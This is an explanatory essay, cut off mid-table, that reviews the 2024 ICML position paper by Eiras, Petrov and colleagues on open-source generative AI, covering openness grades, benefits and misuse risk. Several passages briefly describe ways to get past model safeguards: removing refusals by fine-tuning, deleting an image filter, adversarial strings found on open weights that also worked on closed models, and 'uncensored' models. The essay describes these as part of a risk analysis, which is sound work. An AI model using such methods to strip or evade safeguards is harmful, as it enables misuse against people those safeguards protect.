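# "Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI": the 2024 Oxford-led position paper

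## 2023 to early 2024: the dispute over open models and how the paper came to be written

Francisco Eiras, Aleksandar Petrov and 22 co-authors, ten of the 24 at the University of Oxford, presented *Position: Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024. They argue that developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content in response to an input) should be free to release their models openly, and encouraged to do so responsibly, while the capabilities of such models stay near those of the time. In May 2024 Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) also released an extended version, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, with nearly the same authors.

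### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through it and adjusts the weights until its predictions of the next word improve. Anyone with the weights and a modest program to run them can use the model. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave figures for the largest version of Llama 2, the language model Meta released in 2023. The file took up about 129 gigabytes. By their estimate, training had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, and anyone could then run the model on rented hardware for about $4 an hour.

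The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and usually sells access through an online interface, or API. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. "Open source" ought to mean more, since programmers use the term for code that anyone may read, change and pass on for any purpose, and a model also has training code and data. In 2023, people used the term loosely. Meta called Llama 2 open source, although its licence excluded commercial developers with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade training other language models on its output. Seger and colleagues apply the term to any model whose architecture and weights are public. "Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI" uses it for models with all their parts released, unless it states otherwise, and grades the openness of each part separately.

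Developers can keep a commercial model from helping with, say, a phishing campaign by training it to refuse and by filtering its inputs and outputs. Someone who has the model's weights can remove both safeguards. Seger and colleagues point out that deleting one line of code removes the filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Removing refusals takes a little more work, but it can be done by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. When customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, the company can at least inspect their examples. Giving a model dangerous abilities that it never had is harder, because somebody has to assemble the right data and pay for the computing.

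A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. Other people have copies, and nothing obliges them to delete those copies or install a corrected version. Most users of ordinary software want a patch because the flaw threatens them, but a safety patch to a model often removes a function, so users who wanted that function have a reason to keep the old file. Even limited sharing can lead to this loss of control. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA only to researchers it approved case by case, and within a week someone had leaked them onto the public internet. "Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI" lists the inability to recall weights among the drawbacks of open release.

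### The dispute of 2023

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and for most commercial use. In its announcement, Meta (2023) made the usual case that openness helps innovation, and also said of open release, "we believe it's safer." It argued that outside developers and researchers would stress-test the models and quickly find and solve problems as a community, and that its own teams would learn from this and fix vulnerabilities. Open-source software had earned its good reputation in roughly this way, and much of the later dispute was about whether the analogy holds for models.

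Stanford CRFM's *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* (2023) reports that by October members of Congress had asked Meta's executives to explain why they had released the weights of LLaMA, which the members considered dangerous. In December Meta and IBM launched an AI Alliance to promote openness, and Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, described an industry that had split into camps. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng accusing some corporate lobbyists of trying to persuade policymakers to require licences for large models. Ng added that some of their employers would rather not compete with open source.

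Seger and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the fullest case on the other side, though they did not call for closing all models. They wrote that open release had so far done substantial net good in most software and AI development, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme dangers. They worried about some highly capable models "likely to be developed in the near future", which might help an amateur obtain a biological weapon or an attacker disable critical infrastructure. As a measure of harm on that scale, they cited tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

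Their central argument is about whether openness helps attackers or defenders more, and it starts from software. Publishing a program's code usually helps defenders more, because attackers could often have found the flaws anyway, and a patch is fairly easy to write, usually fixes the flaw completely and reaches everyone through automatic updates. Seger and colleagues find most of these conditions missing for AI models. Researchers do not understand the inner workings of large models well enough to locate the source of a failure, repairs tend to be partial, and no update reaches every copy. Openness has also hurt closed systems. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests when added to them, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. The group calls its conclusion about the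 balance between attack and defence tentative. The balance depends on the model, the use and which parts the developer releases, and better defences could shift it.

Between full release and secrecy Seger and colleagues see a good deal of room:

- In a staged release the developer offers successively larger versions through an API and watches what people do with each. If it has to add many safeguards along the way, that is a warning against ever publishing the weights, since users could then strip those safeguards out.
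- Vetted researchers can download the weights under a gated arrangement, or use a research API that allows freer fine-tuning than the commercial one.
- Outside auditors and red teams (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) can test it before release, and the public can earn bounties for reporting safety failures.

The group admits that these substitutes have drawbacks. Staged release delays the benefits and lets competitors take the market, gated copies can leak, and a company that picks its own auditors may pick friendly ones. The substitutes also help people who want to examine a model more than people who want to build on it. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that open release helps most with finding new applications, which is a large part of what its defenders value.

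Governments were writing rules at the same time. Eiras and colleagues describe President Biden's 2023 executive order as "soft law" that largely relied on voluntary commitments by industry. It asked developers to share safety test results with the federal government and called for regular reports from companies that ran very large computing clusters or worked on "dual-use" models, which the authors explain as civilian and military. They considered the European Union's AI Act the first comprehensive law on general-purpose AI and expected it to be fully in force by 2026. It would give providers of open models a few transparency duties, such as summarizing where their training data came from, and would protect them from liability for much of what others did with the models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" would have heavier duties, but the authors thought legislators had deliberately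 left that category vague.

### A workshop in London and a working group in New York

In the post that announced Llama 2, Meta also launched the Open Innovation AI Research Community, a programme for academics who wanted to study the responsible development and sharing of language models. The Siasat Daily's *Meta launches AI research community to address pressing challenges in AI* describes Meta as the "facilitator" of a member-led group. On its page for the programme, *Open Innovation AI Research Community*, Meta acknowledges that the collaborations bring it feedback on its approach to open source and support its future models.

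The paper began at the community's first workshop, held in London in November 2023. According to Meta, the first working group met in New York in March 2024 to finalise a white paper, which ICML then accepted. Meta's link for that white paper leads to the extended version, so the group may have finished the ICML paper, the extended version or both in New York. Much of the ICML paper already existed by then, since its figures on individual models date from 28 December 2023 and its authors last consulted several web sources at the end of January 2024.

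The authors thank Meta in the acknowledgements for organising the workshop and for travel grants and logistical help "which enabled this collaboration". They add that Meta had no editorial input and that the views are not the company's. They also state in a separate disclaimer that not every author necessarily holds every view in the text. Seger and colleagues include much the same disclaimer, which large groups of authors often need.

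The funding matters more here than it would for a paper on a technical point, because the ICML authors themselves cite economic interests as a reason to doubt concerns about open models. They write that these concerns are "sometimes exaggerated, possibly motivated by the economic interests of market leaders". In the conclusion they drop "sometimes" and "possibly" and call the risks "often exaggerated by these for-profit entities". They cite no evidence about any company's motives in either place. Meta is also a for-profit entity, and it had its own interests in openness. As Seger and colleagues observed, a company that gives a model away can build outsiders' improvements into its products and hire people who already know its tools. If interest is a reason to discount warnings from the sellers of closed models, it is equally a reason to discount Meta's assurance that openness is safer.

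None of this shows that Meta shaped the text. The authors disclosed the support, and nothing contradicts their statement about editorial input. Selection is a likelier influence, since academics who apply to join a programme built around Llama probably lean towards open release already. One co-author, Trevor Darrell of Berkeley, had signed the statement supporting Meta's approach that the company published in July (Meta, 2023). The paper's charge of self-interest does not fit the opponents it cites just before making it. It cites Seger and colleagues as an example of calls to keep generative AI closed, which overstates what they proposed, and none of that group's 22 members gave an AI developer as an affiliation.

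### Authors and versions

Two professors in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science are listed last or nearly last among the extended version's authors. Philip Torr leads the Torr Vision Group, which works on computer vision and machine learning. The group's list of people includes Eiras and Petrov, the first two authors, as well as Christian Schroeder de Witt and Botos Csaba. Jakob Foerster runs the Foerster Lab for AI Research and, before Oxford, was a research scientist at Facebook AI Research, Meta's laboratory, according to his profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The other Oxford authors are Adel Bibi, Fabio Pizzati, Fazl Barez and Matthew Jackson. Authors outside Oxford came from an unusually wide mix of institutions for a machine-learning paper, including the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, Kenyon College, the Institute for Technology & Society in Rio de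 Janeiro and Berklee College of Music.

The authors posted the ICML paper on arXiv on 25 April 2024 and revised it on 24 May. ICML scheduled it for an oral presentation in July. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which addresses the same dispute, also received an oral slot. It also weighs the benefits of open weights against the fact that nobody can monitor or moderate how others use them.

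One sentence of the abstract changed between the arXiv version and the proceedings. In the arXiv version, the authors mention the calls for tighter regulation and warn that such rules are "likely to put at risk" open-source generative AI, which they describe as a budding field. In the proceedings, they replace this prediction with a condition, writing that regulation is important but "it is key that it does not put at risk" the field. The extended version keeps the prediction. The wording in the proceedings fits the authors' own account of the law better, since they describe an American order with few hard requirements and a European act that treats open models leniently and affirms their economic value.

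### Near, mid and long term

The ICML paper's recommendation covers two of three stages, so its scope depends on where the second stage ends. Eiras and colleagues define the stages by adoption and capability, without giving dates, and set them out in the extended version as follows.

| Stage | Technology | Use | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near term | Existing methods: deep learning on large datasets, with designs such as transformers (the basis of language models) and diffusion models (common in image generators) | Early use and experiment, with growing investment | Much as they are |
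| Mid term | The same methods, scaled up; more models that handle several media, act as agents or look up documents as they answer | Widespread | Rising along a predictable curve, without radical improvement |
| Long term | A technological advance, for instance a new paradigm, a departure from traditional deep-learning designs or much more efficient use of data | Not part of the definition | Dramatically greater |

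The long term therefore begins only when a technological advance produces a dramatic gain in capability. The authors give no benchmark score, dangerous ability or other test for telling whether it has begun. Their definitions also don't clearly cover a dramatic gain that comes from merely scaling up existing methods. The mid term excludes radical improvement, and the long term would include this case only if the scaling itself counted as the advance.

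Much of the argument about safety depends on the definitions. The ICML authors place catastrophic threats in the long term, so they conclude that safety in the earlier stages "primarily means" keeping models from producing toxic content, giving dangerous advice and following malicious instructions. Seger and colleagues would have agreed with much of that for the models of 2023, but they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation could already be capable enough to pose some extreme risks. Under the three-stage scheme, a next generation produced by ordinary scaling would still belong to the mid term, for which the ICML authors advise release.

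In the impact statement at the end of the ICML paper, the authors tie their conclusion to these premises. They write that their risk assessment has "fundamental assumptions" and must be redone if disruptive and unpredictable changes violate them.

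## December 2023 to May 2024: how open the language models of the time were

In *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gathered new data on how much developers had released of their language models. They split each of 40 models into twelve parts and graded every part for openness. Their later argument relies on these grades, because several of the benefits they claim for open release depend on data and code as well as weights.

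### Twelve parts and five grades

Developers train a language model in up to three steps. First, they pre-train it on text mostly scraped from the internet. Next, they fine-tune it on high-quality examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Finally, they align it with human preferences, often by having people compare its answers, to turn it into a chatbot or some other application. Each step has its own code and data, making six parts in total.

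Four more parts are used for evaluation: the code for general tests, the code for automatic safety tests, the developer's in-house benchmarks of usefulness, and the data for safety tests, such as prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The last two parts are the inference code, which runs the model, and the weights.

Code gets a grade from C1 (unreleased) to C5 (free of restrictions). Data gets D1 to D5, and the authors count weights as data. D2 means that people can reach the part only through a paid API. For anything the developer has published, the grade depends on the licence, which earns one point for each of five permissions:

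- to use the part for research
- to use it for any commercial purpose
- to modify it as one likes, with notice
- to hold copyright in a derivative work
- to publish a derivative under a different licence

| Points | Authors' label | Code | Data and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Highly restrictive | C2 | D3 |
| 2–3 | Moderately restrictive | C3 | D3 |
| 4 | Slightly restrictive | C4 | D4 |
| 5 | Restriction free | C5 | D5 |

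Meta's licence for Llama 2 gets three points, for allowing research, commercial use and copyright in derivatives, but none for free modification or relicensing. The inference code therefore gets C3 and the weights D3. Meta kept the code and data for all three training steps private, so the code gets C1 and the data D1. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, gets the top grade in every graded part. OpenAI released only some evaluation code for GPT-4. The D2 grade for GPT-4's weights is generous, since API customers never receive them.

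### What developers had released

The 40 models date from 2019 to 2023. "Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI" selects models that scored highly on any of three measures: rating on Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare the answers of competing models; citations on Google Scholar; and the previous month's downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It then adds others for diversity. The figures are from 28 December 2023.

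The last column below counts the models for which people could obtain the part itself, out of those with a known grade. Access through an API alone does not count.

| Part | Llama 2 | Pythia | GPT-4 | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training code | C1 | C5 | C1 | 15 of 40 |
| Pre-training data | D1 | D5 | D1 | 14 of 36 |
| Fine-tuning code | C1 | n/a | C1 | 6 of 24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning data | D1 | n/a | D1 | 1 of 14 |
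| Alignment code | C1 | n/a | C1 | 0 of 8 |
| Alignment data | D1 | n/a | D1 | 1 of 9 |
| General evaluation code | C1 | C5 | C5 | 16 of 39 |
| Automatic safety evaluation code | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0 of 5 |
| In-house usefulness benchmarks | n/a | n/a | D1 | 0 of 8 |
| Safety evaluation data | D1 | n/a | D1 | 4 of 13 |
| Inference code | C3 | C5 | C1 | 23 of 40 |
| Weights | D3 | D5 | D2 | 23 of 40 |

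The same 23 models had both downloadable weights and public inference code. Six more were available only through an API, and the developers of the other eleven offered neither weights nor an API. The paper describes this as a balance between open and closed, with training data and safety evaluation skewed towards closed.

The skew is strongest in the data for the later training steps. BigScience published the supervised fine-tuning data for BLOOM, but the only open alignment data was for a 2021 Anthropic model whose weights the company kept private. So nobody could download any of these 40 models along with its alignment data.

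Nine developers' models have a D1 for safety data, and eight of those nine also have private weights. Only three of the 23 open-weight models have any grade for safety data, and only two have one for safety code. The skew in safety evaluation is therefore mostly a finding about closed models, as the table has almost no evidence either way for open-weight models.

### How much weight the grades can bear

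The evidence on safety is thin because 197 of the table's 480 cells are marked "not applicable". Another seven are marked unknown, and 276 have a grade. Many of the "not applicable" entries are reasonable, since developers did not align models with human feedback before 2022, according to the paper. The entry is harder to interpret for safety tests, because the paper does not distinguish tests that would make no sense from tests the developer never ran. Meta gets a D1 for testing Llama 2 but withholding the data, while a developer that ran no safety tests could get "not applicable", which looks better than a low grade. Pythia's perfect grades cover five of the twelve parts.

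The five-step scale is also less fine-grained in practice than it appears. Of the 276 grades, 256 are at the extremes, with 167 parts fully closed and 89 fully open. Licence scores account for 14 of the 20 grades in between, and API access for the other six.

The score does not reflect some large differences between licences. None of its five points depends on whether people may use the model for any purpose. BLOOM's weights come under the Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which scores four points and loses one only for relicensing. Yet that licence and Meta's both restrict harmful uses, as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse observe in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024). Llama 2 also gets the full point for "any" commercial purpose despite the bar on the largest companies. This gap in the score has since become more important. *open source ai discovery*, a study of model licences with preliminary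 results from October 2025, reports that usage restrictions are increasingly common, especially in the licences of flagship models.

Because D2 is reserved for APIs, D3 covers every score from zero to three points. The licence for OPT, an earlier Meta model, allows only research use of the weights and earns one point. Llama 2's licence lets most businesses build products and earns three. Both sets of weights get D3, although the difference between their licences would matter greatly to a company choosing a model.

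The authors acknowledge another limitation. GLM-130B, Falcon and GPT-4 all get C1 for pre-training code because none of their developers released it, but the developers of GLM-130B and Falcon described their training procedures in detail and OpenAI did not. Those descriptions make GLM-130B and Falcon far more useful to someone trying to reproduce a model.

The grading also appears uneven. Stable LM's pre-training data and weights have the same Creative Commons licence, but the data is graded D4 and the weights D5. When the authors republished the table in May 2024, they moved four of the model's parts from fully closed to fully open.

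Finally, the figure of 23 of 40 depends on which models were chosen. The paper gives no cut-off for any of its three measures, and only 13 of the models had an Arena rating. GPT-2, with 18 million downloads in a month, counts as much as GLM-130B, with 345. A different selection could easily have reversed the majority, but only a very different one would have overturned the result for fine-tuning and alignment data, where two of 23 graded cells are open.

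### The update of May 2024

For the extended version, Eiras and colleagues updated the figures on 8 May 2024 and added five models released that spring: DBRX, Jamba, Command R, Command R+ and Llama 3. All five had downloadable weights but no open pre-training data. In the introduction, Eiras and colleagues now report a "notable skew towards closed source in model weights", but in the results section they again describe a balance, which the table supports.

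It also shows that developers increasingly released weights without the pre-training data, a change the paper does not discuss. Of the 19 open-weight models released before July 2023, at least 13 had public pre-training data. Of the nine released from July 2023 to April 2024, only Falcon did.

"Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI" also plots each model's Arena rating against the share of its parts that were closed. It concludes that the most open models, "such as Pythia or T5", performed worst and that closed models outperformed open ones. Only 17 of the 45 models had ratings. The lowest was 804, for the first LLaMA, whose pre-training code Meta never released. Pythia (896) and T5 (877) were both rated higher.

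Age and size confound the comparison. T5 dates from 2019 and has 11 billion parameters (individual weights), and Pythia dates from 2022 and has 12 billion. GPT-4 and Gemini, rated 1,259 and 1,250, came out in 2023, and their developers did not disclose their size. Researchers had learned a great deal in between, and the companies with the most to spend had commercial reasons to publish less. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are about equally open, with similar licences and closed training data, and both have 70 billion parameters. They came out nine months apart and are rated 1,089 and 1,210, a gain that openness cannot explain. Llama 3 also rated above two closed models, GPT-3.5-turbo (1,117) and Claude 2 (1,119). The plot shows that the highest-rated models of May 2024 had mostly closed components, but not whether publishing those components would have made the models worse.

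### Other ways to measure openness

In the same months, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, two linguists at Radboud University, studied how open models were, but only those that developers advertised as open. They graded 40 text generators as open, partial or closed on each of 14 dimensions. Five dimensions cover the availability of code, data and weights, six cover documentation, and three cover access and licensing. Unlike Eiras and colleagues, they give developers credit for describing a model's training in detail, but they have no dimension for safety tests.

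Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared BloomZ, a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions, with Llama 2. BigScience published BloomZ's code and documented its training data at length, while Meta described Llama 2's data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Roughly the bottom third of the 40 models they ranked offered weights and little else, and Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral all ranked low. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use the term "open-washing" for claiming that a model is open because its weights are available. They also warn against judging a model by its licence alone, because a company can attach an approved licence to the part that outsiders find hardest to interpret.

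The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, defines open-source AI with a yes-or-no test. The definition, which its *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025) dates to October 2024, requires the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not always require the data themselves. In a thread on the initiative's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse objected that any binary definition gives corporate lobbyists "a single pressure point". They preferred to measure openness by degree, and the European Open Source AI Index now grades models that way. Researchers can use a graded measure to see which parts are missing, but regulators eventually need a cutoff to decide who qualifies for an exemption.

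Very few prominent models would meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the description of training data that the definition requires. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report had licences approved by the initiative, but the initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that such a licence does not make a model open-source AI.

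### Disclosure in 2025 and 2026

Information about training data has remained scarce. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though only nine indicators were unchanged, so part of the fall may come from the stricter test. On the 34 indicators about the data, computing and other resources behind a model, companies averaged 9.2. IBM met all 34, which suggests that secrecy about training is largely a choice. Among open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

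In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) used 24 of the index's indicators to audit what developers had disclosed about pre-training in 41 releases. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 indicators, and the 14 open-source releases met an average of 16.07. Some of that difference arises because access to code and data counted towards the score and also determined which group a release belonged to. Developers stated the size of the training data for 23 of the open-weight releases, but how they had acquired it for only five. Later releases did not reliably score higher than earlier ones. In 24 comparisons within model families, the score fell eleven times and rose six times. The Llama series went from 10 to 6 and then to 8.

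Reporting on safety evaluations has changed somewhat. Wan and colleagues found that companies now tend to disclose the results of risk evaluations, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company published what others would need to check how well its safeguards work. Open-weight models can also be tampered with, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found tests of how a model behaves after tampering in the documentation of only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found safety-specific fields in the documentation of 376 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. These fields do not necessarily contain test results or the prompts and code that Eiras and colleagues had looked for.

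## April 2024: how the paper weighed misuse against the benefits of open release

In the central part of the ICML paper, Eiras and colleagues compare open models with closed ones and set aside the benefits and harms that both share. They generally assume full release, a standard that hardly any of the models they had just graded met. They also caution that definitive conclusions are hard to reach because tests of AI systems give only partial evidence about real-world use.

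### The benefits

Researchers are the most obvious beneficiaries of open models. Through an API they can see a model's answers, but often not the probabilities it gave to each possible next word. With the weights they can examine the model's inner workings and repeat one another's experiments. The paper's best example of the benefit is direct preference optimisation, a cheaper way of training a model on human preferences, which it credits to the availability of open code, data and models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 others, adds that developers of closed models regularly retire them, after which nobody can reproduce results that relied on them. Some studies also need a model without safety filters, for example to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech.

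Open release gives businesses more control over the models they use. A company that builds a product on an API depends on a supplier who may change or withdraw the model without warning. With its own copy, the company can fine-tune the model, keep its data in-house and run the model on a device. Eiras and colleagues expect this to matter especially for agents, which take digital or physical actions. As evidence of demand, they cite venture capitalists' investments and a news article with 16 examples of companies using open models. This evidence shows some interest, but not how much anyone gained. Kapoor and colleagues mention that developers of open models generally don't see the user feedback and logs that help developers of closed models improve theirs.

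The argument about cost is weaker. The weights may be free, but a company still pays for staff, oversight and computing. In the extended version, Eiras and colleagues cite cost comparisons in which large organisations with specific requirements benefit far more than small ones. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that open models could help companies in low-income countries, which often can't afford closed ones. They expect outside firms that host open models to bring the price down.

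The paper has better evidence that existing models serve some languages badly. It cites two studies, one of them by Petrov, Torr, Bibi and others, of how models split text into tokens, the fragments by which commercial services usually charge. The same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so some users pay more for it. Open models can have the same flaw, but outsiders can adapt them. The paper's examples are Latxa, a model for Basque, and LeoLM, a model for German. Both teams adapted Llama 2 without Meta's training data.

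Eiras and colleagues cite a survey in which 61 per cent of people were ambivalent about trusting AI or unwilling to trust it. They argue that open release helps because anyone can inspect a model without asking permission. The survey does not show that openness would reduce distrust, and they acknowledge that most citizens could not follow the technical material. They also expect developers who publish or describe their training data to help resolve copyright disputes. But they observe that researchers who probe models for copyrighted text may set off class-action lawsuits, which gives developers a good reason to keep their data private.

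Open release could also save energy, because people who reuse a model do not have to train their own, and outsiders can look for waste in published code. The paper gives no estimate of the saving. It also argues that open models let people outside the largest organisations take part in AI development, though it calls even these models "currently undemocratic" because developers, most of them for-profit, have already made the key decisions.

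### Three points about safety

Eiras and colleagues are concerned with two kinds of harm. Some people will deliberately use AI for personalised scams, harassment, sexually explicit content or disinformation. Others, such as people with mental health problems, may act on a model's bad advice.

"Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI" argues that openness advances safety research. Researchers can search open training datasets, such as the Pile, for toxic content and study how fine-tuning strengthens or removes a model's safeguards. Meta released Llama Guard, a model that screens the inputs and outputs of other models, and Hugging Face runs a public leaderboard of safety evaluations.

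The paper acknowledges that people can alter an open model to produce unsafe content. It cites GPT4Chan and the "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, which are designed to follow any instruction. It counters that researchers have made closed models just as unsafe, and that open research may reduce the danger.

Eiras and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can recall an open model. A developer can change the licence, but some well-meaning users will not hear of the change and malicious ones will ignore it. In the ICML version, they ask developers and hosting sites to follow responsible release policies. In the extended version, they add that attackers may lose interest in old open models as better closed models with better monitoring appear. This argument depends on closed models staying ahead, but in the ICML version they expect the performance gap to narrow significantly. It also assumes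 closed developers have an advantage in monitoring, which they play down when discussing their opponents' claims.

### Four disputed claims

The paper disputes that closed models have inherently stronger safeguards. It first acknowledges that several studies had found fewer safety and security risks in closed models, citing three, one of them led by co-author Paul Röttger. It then cites studies in which researchers got past closed models' safeguards, and theoretical work suggesting that preventing all undesirable behaviour may be impossible. It concludes from this that closed models are not clearly "safer". The studies show that closed models' safeguards can fail, but not that they fail as often as those of open models, or for attackers with as little skill.

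A closed developer also has defences outside the model, such as filtering requests and cutting off abusive customers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, content filters are very effective at reducing misuse, although some attacks defeat them. Attacks on safeguards in general had become less successful by then but still succeeded relatively often. Eiras and colleagues expected the gap between open and closed models to narrow, partly because open safeguards would improve and partly because attacks would get stronger, which would narrow the gap only by making closed models less safe.

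The paper next disputes the claim that developers can always restrict access to closed models. It argues that thieves can steal a model, insiders can leak it and competitors can imitate it, and that some customers, such as governments, run closed models on their own machines. It cites the leaks of Meta's first LLaMA and of a Mistral model, the latter by an early customer, and the reverse engineering of NeuralHash, Apple's program for matching images. These cases show that developers can't always restrict access. But Meta had given LLaMA to researchers, Mistral had given its model to customers, and Apple had put NeuralHash on its devices, so none of the cases shows a developer losing a model that had stayed on its own servers.

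Eiras and colleagues argue that regulating large companies will not reliably make closed models safe, because some companies had released closed models with poor safeguards and criminals can build and sell their own models. To show that criminals are hard to stop, they cite, among other sources, a 2015 news article about a schism in "the wealthiest mafia in the world", which has little to do with language models. Their point that criminals ignore regulation is reasonable, but rules could still make the companies that obey them safer. The criminals' own tools may even count against open release, which would be partly responsible for any built from open weights. Kapoor and colleagues could not tell whether products advertised on the dark web for finding software flaws used open models.

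The last claim the paper disputes is that a model's provider must solve every safety problem. The paper argues that harm depends on the situation and on what the user can do in the real world. Someone who wants to make a weapon still needs materials and equipment, and may find the same information by searching the web. Internet providers, social media companies and the police also protect people. These points are true, but few people would say that the provider must solve every problem. It is harder to say how much protection is lost when the provider's safeguards are removed. A scammer needs no rare materials, and the police are unlikely to notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone who is ill.

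### What developers should do, and when

Eiras and colleagues make five recommendations to developers:

- Publish training and evaluation data, and record where the data came from, who owns them and what changes people made to them.
- Evaluate new models before release, and develop open benchmarks for particular fields and for safety.
- Audit security at several levels, with automated tests and human experts, and let outside researchers test the model in a controlled setting.
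- Compare each open model with its closest commercial closed alternative.
- Study the wider effects on society, including energy use and how well the data represent different groups.

A developer who followed this advice would find more flaws before release and give outsiders more to check. But the paper doesn't specify a test result that should stop a release, and nothing on the list makes safeguards harder to remove after release.

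The paper also holds that release should be voluntary and encourages it only "in as much as it makes economic sense" for the developer. It argues that forcing companies to publish their models would put investment at risk. This is a sensible concern, but a developer's profits do not include most of the effects that the paper discusses. Misuse harms scam victims, and much of the benefit of release goes to researchers elsewhere. A company may find it profitable to release weights, which attract users, but not data, which help competitors and may invite lawsuits.

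This could also explain why developers had kept so much closed. The paper names companies' public warnings about open models as one of the main causes but gives no evidence, and its remarks about money suggest a simpler explanation.

### Counting effects and weighing them

Eiras and colleagues do not estimate how common or damaging any of the harms is, or how much more likely open release makes it. They don't measure most of the benefits either. A figure in the extended version of the paper lists twelve positive effects and two negative ones, but this imbalance depends on how they divided the effects. They list flexibility, freedom for developers and service to diverse communities separately, although all three come largely from people's ability to modify a model. A single entry for unsafe content covers scams, harassment, sexual images, disinformation and more.

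The entries also depend on different parts of a model. For some of them, the table below shows what people need besides the code that runs the model.

| Effect | What people need |
|---|---|
| Adapting a model to a business or a neglected language | Weights, and a licence that allows changes |
| Running a model on one's own machines | Weights |
| Studying a model's inner workings | Weights |
| Tracing a model's bias to its source | Weights and training data |
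| Checking whether a model learned from a copyrighted work | Training data, or a good description of them |
| Avoiding the energy cost of training another model | Weights |
| Finding waste in the training process | Training code |
| Removing a model's safeguards in order to misuse it | Weights |

A developer who releases only weights therefore creates all of the main misuse risk but only some of the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues qualify their own list of benefits by noting that weights alone do not guarantee transparency about data, labour or energy use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, likewise says that the benefits depend on how much the developer shares. The ICML paper urges developers to publish more, but its case for release is strongest for models released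 with more than their weights, which few companies offered.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a more exact way to assess misuse. They define marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. An analyst works through six steps for one kind of misuse at a time. One of their two worked examples concerns sexual images of real people, altered without their consent.

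1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here the culprits are individuals or online groups who alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and users of one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 such images with older techniques.
3. Establish what defences exist. Platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across several of them.
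4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and others could then use the result with far less skill than Photoshop requires. Closed developers could enforce restrictions that users of open models easily avoided, and real victims had already come forward.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many of the models run on a laptop or phone, so nobody can stop their spread, but platforms and authorities can act against specially tailored models and the images themselves.
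6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Better safeguards on future models would not affect the models already in circulation, for example, and abusers can move to small or anonymous platforms.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk in this case. They found the marginal risk low at the time in their other example, the automated search for software vulnerabilities. An overall verdict on "misuse" would hide this difference. "Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI" includes sexually explicit content in its list of harms but doesn't assess it separately.

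Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies of misuse, including the malware discussion by Seger's group, and found that only one, on child sexual abuse material, completed all six steps. An incomplete study cannot show on its own that open models increase the risk, but they stress that it is not necessarily flawed.

### Personalised scams as a test

The same steps can show how far Eiras and colleagues got in assessing a harm they identify. The table draws on both versions of their paper.

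| Step | What the authors supply for personalised scams | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Bad actors may use AI for scams; fraud takes low to medium skill against one person and very high skill at scale | Who the scammers are and how they would use a model |
| Existing risk | Nothing specific | The number of such scams and the losses without open models |
| Existing defences | Internet, cloud and social media companies and the police; a rating of "excellent" against fraud at scale | How often these defences stop a personalised message |
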